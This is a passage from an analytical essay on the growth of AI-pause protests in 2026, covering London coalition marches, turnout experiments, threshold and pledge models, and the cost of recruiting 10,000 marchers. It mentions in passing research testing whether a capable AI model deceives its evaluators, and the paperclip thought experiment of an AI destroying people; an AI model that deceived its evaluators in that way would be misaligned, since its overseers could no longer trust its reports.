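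If organizing is short, the personal invitations should work about as well as they did in the Dutch case or at least come within reach of it. Even 2% of the third group would be 40 people, and the standard error would be

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points

so nobody could mistake it for zero. Applied to London's 4.2 million supporters of a ban, 2% would be 84,000 marchers, and the campaign would have a strong case for hiring as many organizers as donors would pay for. If nobody in the group came, the true rate would very probably be below 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. Inviting every supporter in London personally would then produce at most about 6,300 marchers, at enormous cost.

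Real campaigns ask the keenest people first, so their early success rates are a poor guide to how the next thousand people will respond. A random sample matters because it estimates the success rate with the average sympathizer, which determines whether a tenth organizer is worth hiring.

Low turnout could reflect either something specific to the pause or a dislike of strangers' invitations to any march. To check, researchers could invite another random group to a march for a different cause that its members had told the pollster they supported. If 2% went to that march and almost none went to the march for a pause, the problem would be specific to the pause. Turnout in the group that met locally first would show whether friendlier recruiting helps, and turnout at the next march would show whether the effect lasts.

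The telephone group would need about 330 hours at ten minutes a person, which eleven volunteers could cover in a month by each giving 7.5 hours a week. Polling 13,300 people would probably be the largest expense. It might take a sizable part of PauseAI UK's yearly budget, but it would be a small expense for any funder that already spends millions on AI safety research.

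## Would a broader coalition bring more people?

Random invitations would measure the response to one request, to march for a pause because AI might kill everyone. Organizers could also invite anyone who objects to AI, whether over jobs, art, schools, weapons, surveillance or data centers, and hope that a bigger crowd makes up for a less precise message. Campaigners tried both kinds of march in 2026.

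### The London coalition march

PauseAI UK marched in London on 28 February with Pull the Plug and several smaller groups, advertising the event as the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups". One partner, Assemble, campaigns for citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lottery hear evidence and recommend policy. A pause would have satisfied only some of the participants, going by the groups' aims in PauseAI's press release and what marchers told Transformer's reporter.

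| Who | What they wanted | What a pause on training would do |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK | A global halt to frontier research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely | Meet the demand |
| Pull the Plug | An end to harms from current AI products, and democratic oversight of them | Leave the products on sale |
| Assemble | Citizens' assemblies | Nothing directly |
| Illustrators | An end to AI companies copying their work | Stop copying for larger models, but leave existing ones running |
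| Marchers worried about the environment | Less use of water and energy by data centers | Remove one reason to build more |

The crowd set off from OpenAI's office and stopped outside Meta, Google DeepMind and Google for speeches. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the marchers that they did "not agree on everything" but had all concluded that AI should be slowed down. His colleague Irina Tavera warned about autonomous weapons and argued that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear arms. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time.

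Marchers mentioned data centers and water more than almost anything else. Several thought people mostly used AI for frivolous things such as memes. A musician called Andy wanted licensing that would allow only legitimate uses, and one of the illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Callum Burns-Curd was there because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people.

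The day ended with food and an assembly in a church hall, where people talked in small groups about their fears and what to do about them. One marcher who had come because of extinction risk wrote online afterwards that three of the six people at their table were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. The table's spokesperson mentioned extinction first, then a long list of other concerns, and so did the person who summed up for the whole room. People at another table reported that they all agreed people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

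Organizers on both sides were pleased. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that present and future dangers did not have to compete. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK expected later crowds to make this one look tiny. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, he calls the march a great success in bringing together "historically opposed" interests.

They may not have contributed equally to the crowd, though. Miller says the two groups came in equal numbers, but another participant guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. One marcher estimated that about half the placards were PauseAI's, but organizers handed them out on arrival, so they don't show which group had recruited the people carrying them. If the crowd was 300, PauseAI brought between 75 and 150 people, compared with perhaps 40 at its own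 protest the previous summer. Its turnout evidently grew when it marched with others, but it might have grown as much alone.

### The single-demand marches of November

On 14 November, Stop the AI Race demanded only a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence. In Paris, marchers walked from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy, then to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The route made the demand easy to understand. A French activist calendar, L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, listed the event under ecology and surveillance, so a march with a single demand can still use the channels of broader movements. In an AFP report carried by La Nación, Clémence Peyrot, the executive director of Pause IA, said that companies could not guarantee people's safety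 and that only a treaty between states could stop the race. The Paris march and the San Francisco rally were both smaller than the London coalition march.

A week later, PauseAI UK marched in London without Pull the Plug as a co-organizer, and Yeni Şafak quoted three of the marchers. Chris wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems, Josh feared human extinction, and Alastair expected humanity to lose control. Nobody in the short article mentioned art, water or schools, but it was not a survey of the crowd. "Hundreds" plausibly means at least about 200 people, which is more than PauseAI UK had brought to the coalition march. A narrow demand therefore did not prevent growth, although the group had gained tens of thousands of sign-ups between the two marches.

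The July march in San Francisco combined the two approaches. rf-news names six groups behind it, while Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports a single demand, that chief executives promise a conditional pause. Marchers also brought their own concerns, including rising rents, layoffs and the environment, and one carried a sign reading "Stop slop". The march was the largest of the city's four. Its several sponsors could explain its size, but so could the layoffs and the time of year.

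### What other groups could add

A broader coalition would have more sympathizers, but not many times more, because a majority of Britons already supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. If 60% of London's adults sympathize with such a ban, winning over every adult in the city would increase the number of sympathizers by only two-thirds (100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67). If we count only people who see a high risk of extinction, about a third of adults if Londoners resemble Americans, the number could at most triple. But the February march would have had to be more than 700 times as large to match the Dutch rate.

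A broader coalition could bring more people by giving sympathizers a reason to march and someone to march with. People who would never march over superintelligence might march because a company had copied their drawings. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an organizer's account of a San Francisco march, reports that despite all the flyering, virtually everyone came because they knew someone else who was going. Each new partner therefore brings friends that the other groups don't have. If four groups each have 100 regulars and every regular brings one friend, 800 people will come, provided that nobody is counted twice. One of those groups alone would bring 200.

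Nearer harms also make it easier to start a conversation. The volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's account of the February march met a man who had seen it pass. He asked what her biggest fears about AI were. She thought of warfare and surveillance but found them hard to explain to a stranger, so she talked about data centers. He was a lawyer who used AI every day and worried about his job. They agreed that people should discuss these questions now, and neither had to believe that superintelligence was possible.

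Miller similarly thinks many people will find job losses or autonomous weapons more motivating than extinction, and that these concerns are a "good stepping stone" to worrying about extinction. Weapons may suit a coalition especially well, because they worry both people who care about present wars and people who fear losing control of AI. Research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer, which saw the research.

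But broad protests against technology can be just as small as pause protests. Over the Fourth of July weekend, a hundred or so people in pointed gnome hats danced through New York, chanting against Big Tech on their way to a mock trial of OpenAI and Sam Altman. 404 Media reports that it was the fourth protest of its kind. People could join without being worried about superintelligence, yet the march drew no more people than the pause marches, though its theatrical style may have kept some away.

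### What a pause campaign could lose

Some people who support a pause because they fear extinction dislike the groups they protest alongside. The marcher who described the assembly was attending their first protest, liked most uses of AI, and wanted a treaty because they thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The marcher thought most of the speeches were general complaints about big technology companies, and one speech objected to nuclear power. The marcher might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group they disliked.

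One person's reaction can't show how many others felt the same. If PauseAI and Pull the Plug would each have drawn 150 people on their own, a joint march would be larger than either unless it put off at least half of their combined supporters. But the people it put off could be important to a pause campaign. Miller says that many of his members had never taken part in activism and that PauseAI keeps its tone moderate to appeal to people who are not very political. Those people might feel out of place in a crowd of seasoned protesters.

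The coalition's demands could also conflict. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), its joint statement asked the government to back binding citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions, and also called for a global pause on frontier research. If an assembly decided against a pause, the government could not meet both demands. Supporters of a pause might reasonably expect an assembly to agree with them after hearing the evidence. But one critic in an online discussion of the march feared that assemblies would make poor decisions, as large parts of the public had on vaccines and nuclear power. Another participant replied that assembly members hear from experts and are paid for their time, so they can learn far more than the average voter.

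Another critic in that discussion would not generally endorse broad coalitions without knowing how they were structured and what they were doing. The critic thinks an effective pause would need drastic measures, perhaps including limits on how many specialized chips a private person may own. On this view, politicians will accept such measures only if they understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human and that nobody knows how to control it. Talk of other harms makes this easier to miss. The critic would think differently if campaigners already had a politically realistic policy and only needed more votes for it.

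The objection assumes that people must understand the danger before they can support the remedy. But many voters support laws without following the experts' reasoning, and a government that wanted a treaty could use the votes of people who backed the treaty to protect their jobs. Those people might stop protesting, though, if the government offered retraining but no treaty. PauseAI UK tries to guard against this by keeping its name, sign-up page and demands separate from its partners'. Miller thinks the group would find it harder to weaken its demand because the demand is in its name.

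Hostile commentators will probably mock a march whether it combines many causes or focuses on extinction. Evans (2026) ridiculed the February protest in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a column in the conservative British magazine the *Spectator*. He watched the crowd boo both fossil fuels and nuclear power and compared them to cavemen howling at an eclipse. He also made fun of the chant about everyone dying and of the prediction that AI will take people's jobs, which he had heard made about the silicon chip in the 1970s. If the march had been only about extinction, he would have lost the joke about nuclear power but could still have written the rest of the column.

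Supporters may find it easier to defend a single demand. Sloan, the novelist who marched because the demand was specific, writes that he came out "in support of simplicity and clarity" as much as anything else. A coalition can keep that advantage if the groups share one demand and let marchers give their own reasons for it, as they did in July.

### Why present-harm and extinction campaigners distrust each other

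The disagreement began among researchers. AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, grew quickly once companies and governments began using AI systems and people documented the damage. AI safety grew partly out of writing by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines that might escape human control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes ethics researchers as concerned with injustice and tangible harms, and safety researchers as trying to anticipate the risks of more capable systems.

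*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzed the connections among more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers were mostly linked to others in their own field, with only fragile connections between the two. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, traces some of the quarrel between the fields to a disagreement about method. Some researchers study an AI model as a device with measurable functions, while others think that its meaning and effects depend on the society that uses it. The first group might test whether a more capable model deceives its evaluators, while the second might study what an employer does with the model it already has.

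Ethics researchers also have moral objections. When Rolling Stone asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about risks that the researcher Timnit Gebru had described, he answered that being replaced by smarter machines was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva quotes this as an example of treating harm to Black people as too small to count as a catastrophe. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and trace the ideas behind much of AI safety to the eugenics movement. That is a serious accusation, but it doesn't show whether a pause would help or hurt the people whom eugenicists despised, and a marcher can fear extinction without sharing those ideas.

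People worried about extinction often think that complaints about AI's water use are mistaken, or that a campaign for fairer AI would not prevent extinction. They also tend to like technology more than people who campaign on those issues. These attitudes make it hard for the two groups to campaign together, even when both want companies to slow down.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarizes Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of four ways researchers in the two fields deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", in which they work on shared problems. The London march looks most like coexistence. The groups walked together but kept their own demands, and in the autumn they planned separate marches two weeks apart. Still, people who might once have argued online ate together and discussed what they feared.

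Relations between campaigners seem to have improved in 2026, at least in London, but the academic dispute continues. Silva's paper appeared in November, months after the march. Activists may cooperate more easily because they need one another's supporters, whereas researchers compete for grants, jobs and conference places.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Much of the distrust rests on the claim that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI causes now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this claim into two steps, first that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment in AI, and second that these effects distract from present harms. The paper challenges both. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it made people want to invest in AI and also worry about where it was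 heading. And more investment wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms, because companies have reason to care about them when their reputations are at risk.

The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the claim that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms, at least for individuals. Reading about extinction raised respondents' concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more overall.

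The experiments were large enough to detect a fairly small distraction effect. If the 10,800 participants were spread evenly over three experiments with four groups each, every group had 900 people. If their answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be

√(1/900 + 1/900) ≈ 0.047

Any one experiment would then have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop if concern about present harms fell by 0.13 points, half as much as concern about catastrophe rose.

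*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues from this result that people who worry about one danger from AI will often worry about others too. It also points out that Hoes called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings, so if she was biased, it was probably against the campaigners, whom the result helps. Chris, the November marcher, fits the argument, since he called cybersecurity concerns "massive" and treated extinction as an additional danger. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

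A person can worry about two things at once more easily than an institution can fund them both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim, but notes that they leave open what happens to research money, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also don't show whether causes compete for protesters' time, since people who read a few headlines in a survey don't have to choose which march to attend.

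Silva's count of conference papers is some evidence on institutions. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290) and overtook ethics. But the total number of papers almost tripled, from about 6,900 to 20,200, so safety accounted for only about a tenth of the growth. Ethics had plenty of room to grow too, and the rise in safety papers alone doesn't show that they displaced other work.

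The rules that AI companies set for themselves are better evidence for the distraction claim. Most of their published safety frameworks specify capabilities that would trigger extra precautions, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Silva found similar triggers for discrimination at only two companies, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. Companies might have ignored discrimination anyway, but their frameworks give present-harm groups a concrete reason to fear that a coalition led by extinction campaigners would leave their members' problems until last.

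## What a march of many thousands would need

Even a coalition whose members trusted one another would start from crowds of a few hundred. Those crowds may not grow one supporter at a time, because many people decide whether to march partly by how many others they expect to be there.

### Thresholds

The best-known version of this idea is in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He assigned each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 will wait for 50 others.

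Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. With two people rioting, the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends there. Ninety-nine people are the same in both crowds, and the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. A reporter would probably conclude that the first town was full of radicals and the second was peaceful.

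The result doesn't depend on such a neat row of thresholds. Granovetter also considered a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is about 12.2, around six people riot. If it is slightly larger, nearly all 100 do, because just enough people have low thresholds to keep others joining.

A march could get stuck in the same way. Suppose 300 Londoners will march whatever happens, and another 100,000 would come if they expected at least 2,000 others. Every march would then draw only 300 people, and observers would blame apathy. More organizing would achieve little until it brought in another 1,700 people, after which turnout would rise sharply.

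The model is easy to misuse because nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so a campaigner can always claim to be one person short of a cascade. Unlike people already in a square, marchers decide at home, guessing turnout from the size of the last march, so a cascade would take months. The model also assumes that a larger crowd attracts people, whereas the Hong Kong experiment found the opposite. Granovetter and Roland Soong later allowed for people who drop out when a crowd gets too big, but that would hardly apply to a march of 300.

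Hindustan Times reports that people watched the July march in San Francisco from sidewalks, restaurant patios and balconies, and that many filmed it. Some may have been waiting for a bigger crowd and others may not have cared, but a count of marchers doesn't show how many onlookers were in each group.

Granovetter also showed that the number of people who join can change if people give more weight to their friends than to strangers. Someone who would wait for 2,000 strangers to join may need to see only three friends do so, which is one reason to recruit people in groups of friends.

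### Opinions people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran added that people often hide what they think. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), a paper on the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, he called this preference falsification. People who hated their government praised it in public because they feared punishment, so their neighbors, who were doing the same, overestimated its support. Once a few people had protested without being punished, those who were nearly ready joined them, which made joining safer for everyone else.

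In Leipzig, a few thousand people marched in late September 1989 and about 70,000 on 9 October. Kuran cites a survey in which 5% of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected the revolution, while 76% said it had completely surprised them.

This describes public opinion on AI poorly. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and nobody punishes them for it. Some sympathizers are embarrassed by a cause that sounds like science fiction, but that deters people much less than fear of the secret police does.

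Kuran's account fits employees of AI companies better, since they could lose their jobs or their colleagues' respect. One online appeal urged them to come to a San Francisco protest if colleagues came too, because with ten of them there the story would be about "employees attending" rather than any one person. More than 1,200 employees had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, so many of them clearly share some of the marchers' worry. But the letter asked for much less than a pause, and signing it alongside their own chief executive carried little risk.

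### A promise to march if 100,000 others do

Campaigners can try to get around thresholds by asking for conditional pledges. On the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page of the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, people can pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The organizers would then set a date, with at least a month's notice unless an emergency had pushed the total that high. If the pledges never reach 100,000, they will put their effort into other strategies because, they say, small marches "can send the wrong message".

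Economists call this an assurance contract. Nobody has to go first, so everyone in Granovetter's second crowd could sign at once, and the missing person would not matter.

Few people have signed the pledge. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, a post by the page's designer from February 2026 or earlier, counted 711 pledges. By 31 May there were 1,056, and 1,896 people had asked for notice of marches. If the post was about four months old by then, the pledge was gaining roughly 86 people a month. At that pace it would take about 96 years to reach 100,000. If the total instead kept growing by 49% every four months, it would get there in early 2030.

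The pledge counter's designer wanted to pass 1,000 because that seemed the smallest number at which visitors would think the march might happen and the total might snowball. Pledges had only just passed 1,000 in May, and one essayist complained that the AI safety field alone has more people than that.

Comments under the post suggest some reasons for the low number:

- One person found it hard to promise a weekend on an unknown date, since even with 30 days' notice they would be free on fewer than half of all days.
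- Another broadly agreed with the march but not with its statement that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, which they thought less than 50% likely.
- A third had signed despite disagreeing with the book, but thought that the wording would discourage others.

The designer made the pledge page for readers whom the book had already persuaded, and expected a serious campaign to need broader wording. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has since started advertising to a wider public. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) describes a campaign launched in November, with plans for a video in cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. rcc doubts that it will persuade newcomers, because it never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. If the institute sent viewers to the pledge page, the counter would show how many the video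 had moved to act.

People who pledge to march also may not show up. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had made the same promise. It reached 20,000 in 2016, and by 2022 about 6,000 had moved. A much smaller share followed through in 2019, when more than two million people clicked "going" on a joke Facebook event to storm Area 51, an American military base, and about 150 came to its gates.

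Moving house is much harder than a trip to Washington, and the Facebook event was never serious, so neither rate applies directly to a march. If 30% of pledgers came, as in New Hampshire, 100,000 pledges would produce 30,000 marchers. Some of them might also stay home if they expected a crowd far smaller than promised. But a well-publicized march would attract people who had never pledged.

Commenters also argued over whether to aim for 10,000 people first. One pointed to Moscow in 2011, where, by the commenter's figures, a rally of 50,000 to 100,000 against election fraud made people feel safe enough that the next drew 100,000 to 200,000. The designer replied that the first Moscow rally was already huge. They thought a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000 and would use up favors that organizers could ask of famous people only once. They also expected people to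 be more willing to come once than repeatedly.

Another commenter would fly to Washington to join 100,000 people but probably not 10,000, which is some evidence for the higher number. But when the target is nearly a hundred times the current total, people have little reason to believe their signature matters. Separate pledges for each city, which one commenter suggested, would be more believable. A London pledge that took effect at 2,000 people would require a crowd close to the size the city already draws, and would show within months whether people are waiting for others to commit.

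### How large is large enough?

Campaigners sometimes cite the "3.5% rule" from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Chenoweth found no campaign in the data that failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, but later identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and described the figure as a rule of thumb about the past.

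The 3.5% rule doesn't give a target for a pause. Its data cover attempts to remove rulers, not campaigns to change a policy or negotiate a treaty. Few campaigns reached 3.5% of the population, many succeeded with less, and campaigns that were already winning may have drawn more people as a result. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people, well above even the organizers' count for the "No Kings" protests in October 2025.

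A 1983 Dutch demonstration against cruise missiles drew about 3.5% of the population, but two years later the government agreed to accept them. The missiles never arrived, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate them.

Crowd estimates are also too unreliable to set an exact target. Fortune (2017) gives a Reuters reporter's estimate of 15,000 for the 2017 People's Climate March in Washington, while Good Morning America (2017) gives the organizers' figure of more than 150,000. A march of 100,000 is possible in Washington. Brookings (2025) puts the People's March of January 2025, which a coalition of progressive groups organized, at 100,000 or more.

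### Working back from 10,000 marchers

A march of 10,000 in one city is a more useful target for a calculation. It would be about 33 times as large as London's in February 2026. The mobilization funnel can be run backwards to estimate how many people organizers would have to ask, on these assumptions:

- The city is London, with 4.2 million sympathizers, as the 2023 poll implies.
- Everyone who comes is either a volunteer or someone a volunteer asked personally.
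- Each volunteer works five hours a week for twelve weeks. Reaching one sympathizer takes ten minutes, including unanswered calls and conversations with people who disagree, so each volunteer asks 360.
- A paid organizer supervises 25 volunteers. Salary and expenses come to £50,000, for a full year because the volunteers need recruiting and training first.
- Nobody is asked twice, and the last person asked is as willing as the first.

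If r is the share of people asked who march, each volunteer accounts for 360 × r marchers plus one, so

volunteers needed = 10,000 ÷ (1 + 360 × r)

The optimistic rate is the Dutch one, the middle rate is the lower estimate for PauseAI UK's September sign-ups, and the pessimistic rate is a guess.

| Share of those asked who march | Volunteers | Sympathizers asked | Paid organizers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
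| 1 in 18 | 480 | 170,000 | 19 | £1 million |
| 1 in 67 | 1,570 | 565,000 | 63 | £3.1 million |
| 1 in 200 | 3,570 | 1.3 million | 143 | £7.1 million |

At the pessimistic rate, the volunteers would make up more than a third of the marchers. The task would be harder in the San Francisco Bay Area because, on a cautious reading of the polls, it has about 400,000 supporters of a pause, which is less than the number needed in the middle row.

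The last assumption is the least realistic, because organizers reach the keenest people early. But if everyone who said yes to a volunteer also brought a friend, the number of volunteers needed in the three rows would fall to about 240, 850 and 2,200.

Ten times PauseAI UK's budget would cover only the cost in the optimistic row. Maxime Fournes is confident that PauseAI could build a large movement with ten times the money, but that therefore seems to depend on people being about as willing to march as the Dutch were.

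### A disaster with human victims

A lethal accident could both raise the marching rate and lower many people's thresholds for joining. It would have to be clearly an AI system's fault, because a company will blame the user or the hospital if it can. Campaigners would then have to persuade bereaved families to support a halt in training, which the chatbot lawsuits did not seek.

They would also have to move quickly. The Washington marches after Three Mile Island and the Parkland shooting both took place within six weeks. Two paid staff could not recruit and train hundreds of volunteers in that time, so the campaign would need to have its permits, contact lists and local leaders in place beforehand.

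A surge of sign-ups would be an ambiguous sign, as September showed. London's November march implies that between 1 in 20 and 1 in 67 people who sign up attend, so a crowd of 10,000 would need 200,000 to 670,000 sign-ups. A better early sign would be people with no link to any campaign calling their own meetings within two weeks, as residents did around Three Mile Island, and demanding a halt to training.

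### Adoption by a large organization or party

An organization that already has members can skip much of the slow work of organizing a march. The "No Kings" coalition held more than 2,100 events on its first day of action in June 2025 and had planned more than 3,000 for March 2026, according to Information for Practice's *3,000+ No Kings Protests* (2026).

A union with 100,000 members in one region, 60% of them sympathetic, would send about 3,300 people at the Dutch rate, so three such unions could supply a march of about 10,000. But open support from many organizations doesn't guarantee that a campaign will reach its target. Extinction Rebellion asked for 100,000 people outside Parliament in April 2023, with about 200 organizations backing it, and by its own estimate about 60,000 came on the busiest day.

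The sign that a march of many thousands is coming would be a union or church chartering buses for a Saturday and telling each branch how many people to bring. Pittsburgh is a small test, because a new local coalition for an AI treaty includes two unions with about 1,000 members each. If 60% of those members sympathize, the Dutch rate implies about 67 marchers, and a few dozen would be encouraging.

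Support in Congress still comes from individual members. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, says that pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence must be part of Congress's "top priority". Progressive Democrats of America, which works inside the Democratic Party, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The party itself would be starting to adopt the cause if its leaders scheduled a vote on the Sanders and Casar bill and local Democratic committees invited their members to a march for it.

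### Steady chapter building

Campaigners can follow the third route without waiting for anyone else, but it is slow. At Joseph Miller's rate of one doubling every seven months, London's march of 300 would grow to 10,000 around January 2029 and 100,000 around January 2031. That may be too late for people who expect superintelligence soon. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

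Finding volunteers could take just as long. PauseAI gets about 200 applications a month worldwide. If a quarter came from around London and half of those became dependable volunteers, the city would gain 25 a month. Reaching 480 would take 19 months and reaching 1,570 more than five years, even if nobody quit.

In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) looks to the nuclear freeze movement for lessons on AI. That movement grew much faster than the protests against AI have. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, published its founding call in 1980, and the mass rally in New York took place in June 1982. But its organizers could draw on churches, older peace groups, and a public that had feared nuclear war for decades. Jedlička thinks that protests against AI may also grow if they combine with other grievances, such as surveillance, but doesn't say when.

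New chapters don't necessarily bring larger crowds. An American organizer said in an online debate that attendance at her group's San Francisco protests had stayed at 25 to 40 while the number of cities grew. PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty* set out from the Capitol to ask the State Department to begin negotiations. Its event page shows an attendance of seven, though others may have come without registering. The pledge's organizers hope to see 100,000 people in the same city.

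The best early sign would be marchers who come back and bring people the organizers have never met. PauseAI UK could measure this by asking people at each march who invited them and whether they had marched before. Crowd size would matter too. If Miller's rate holds, a London march in April 2027 should draw about 1,200 people.
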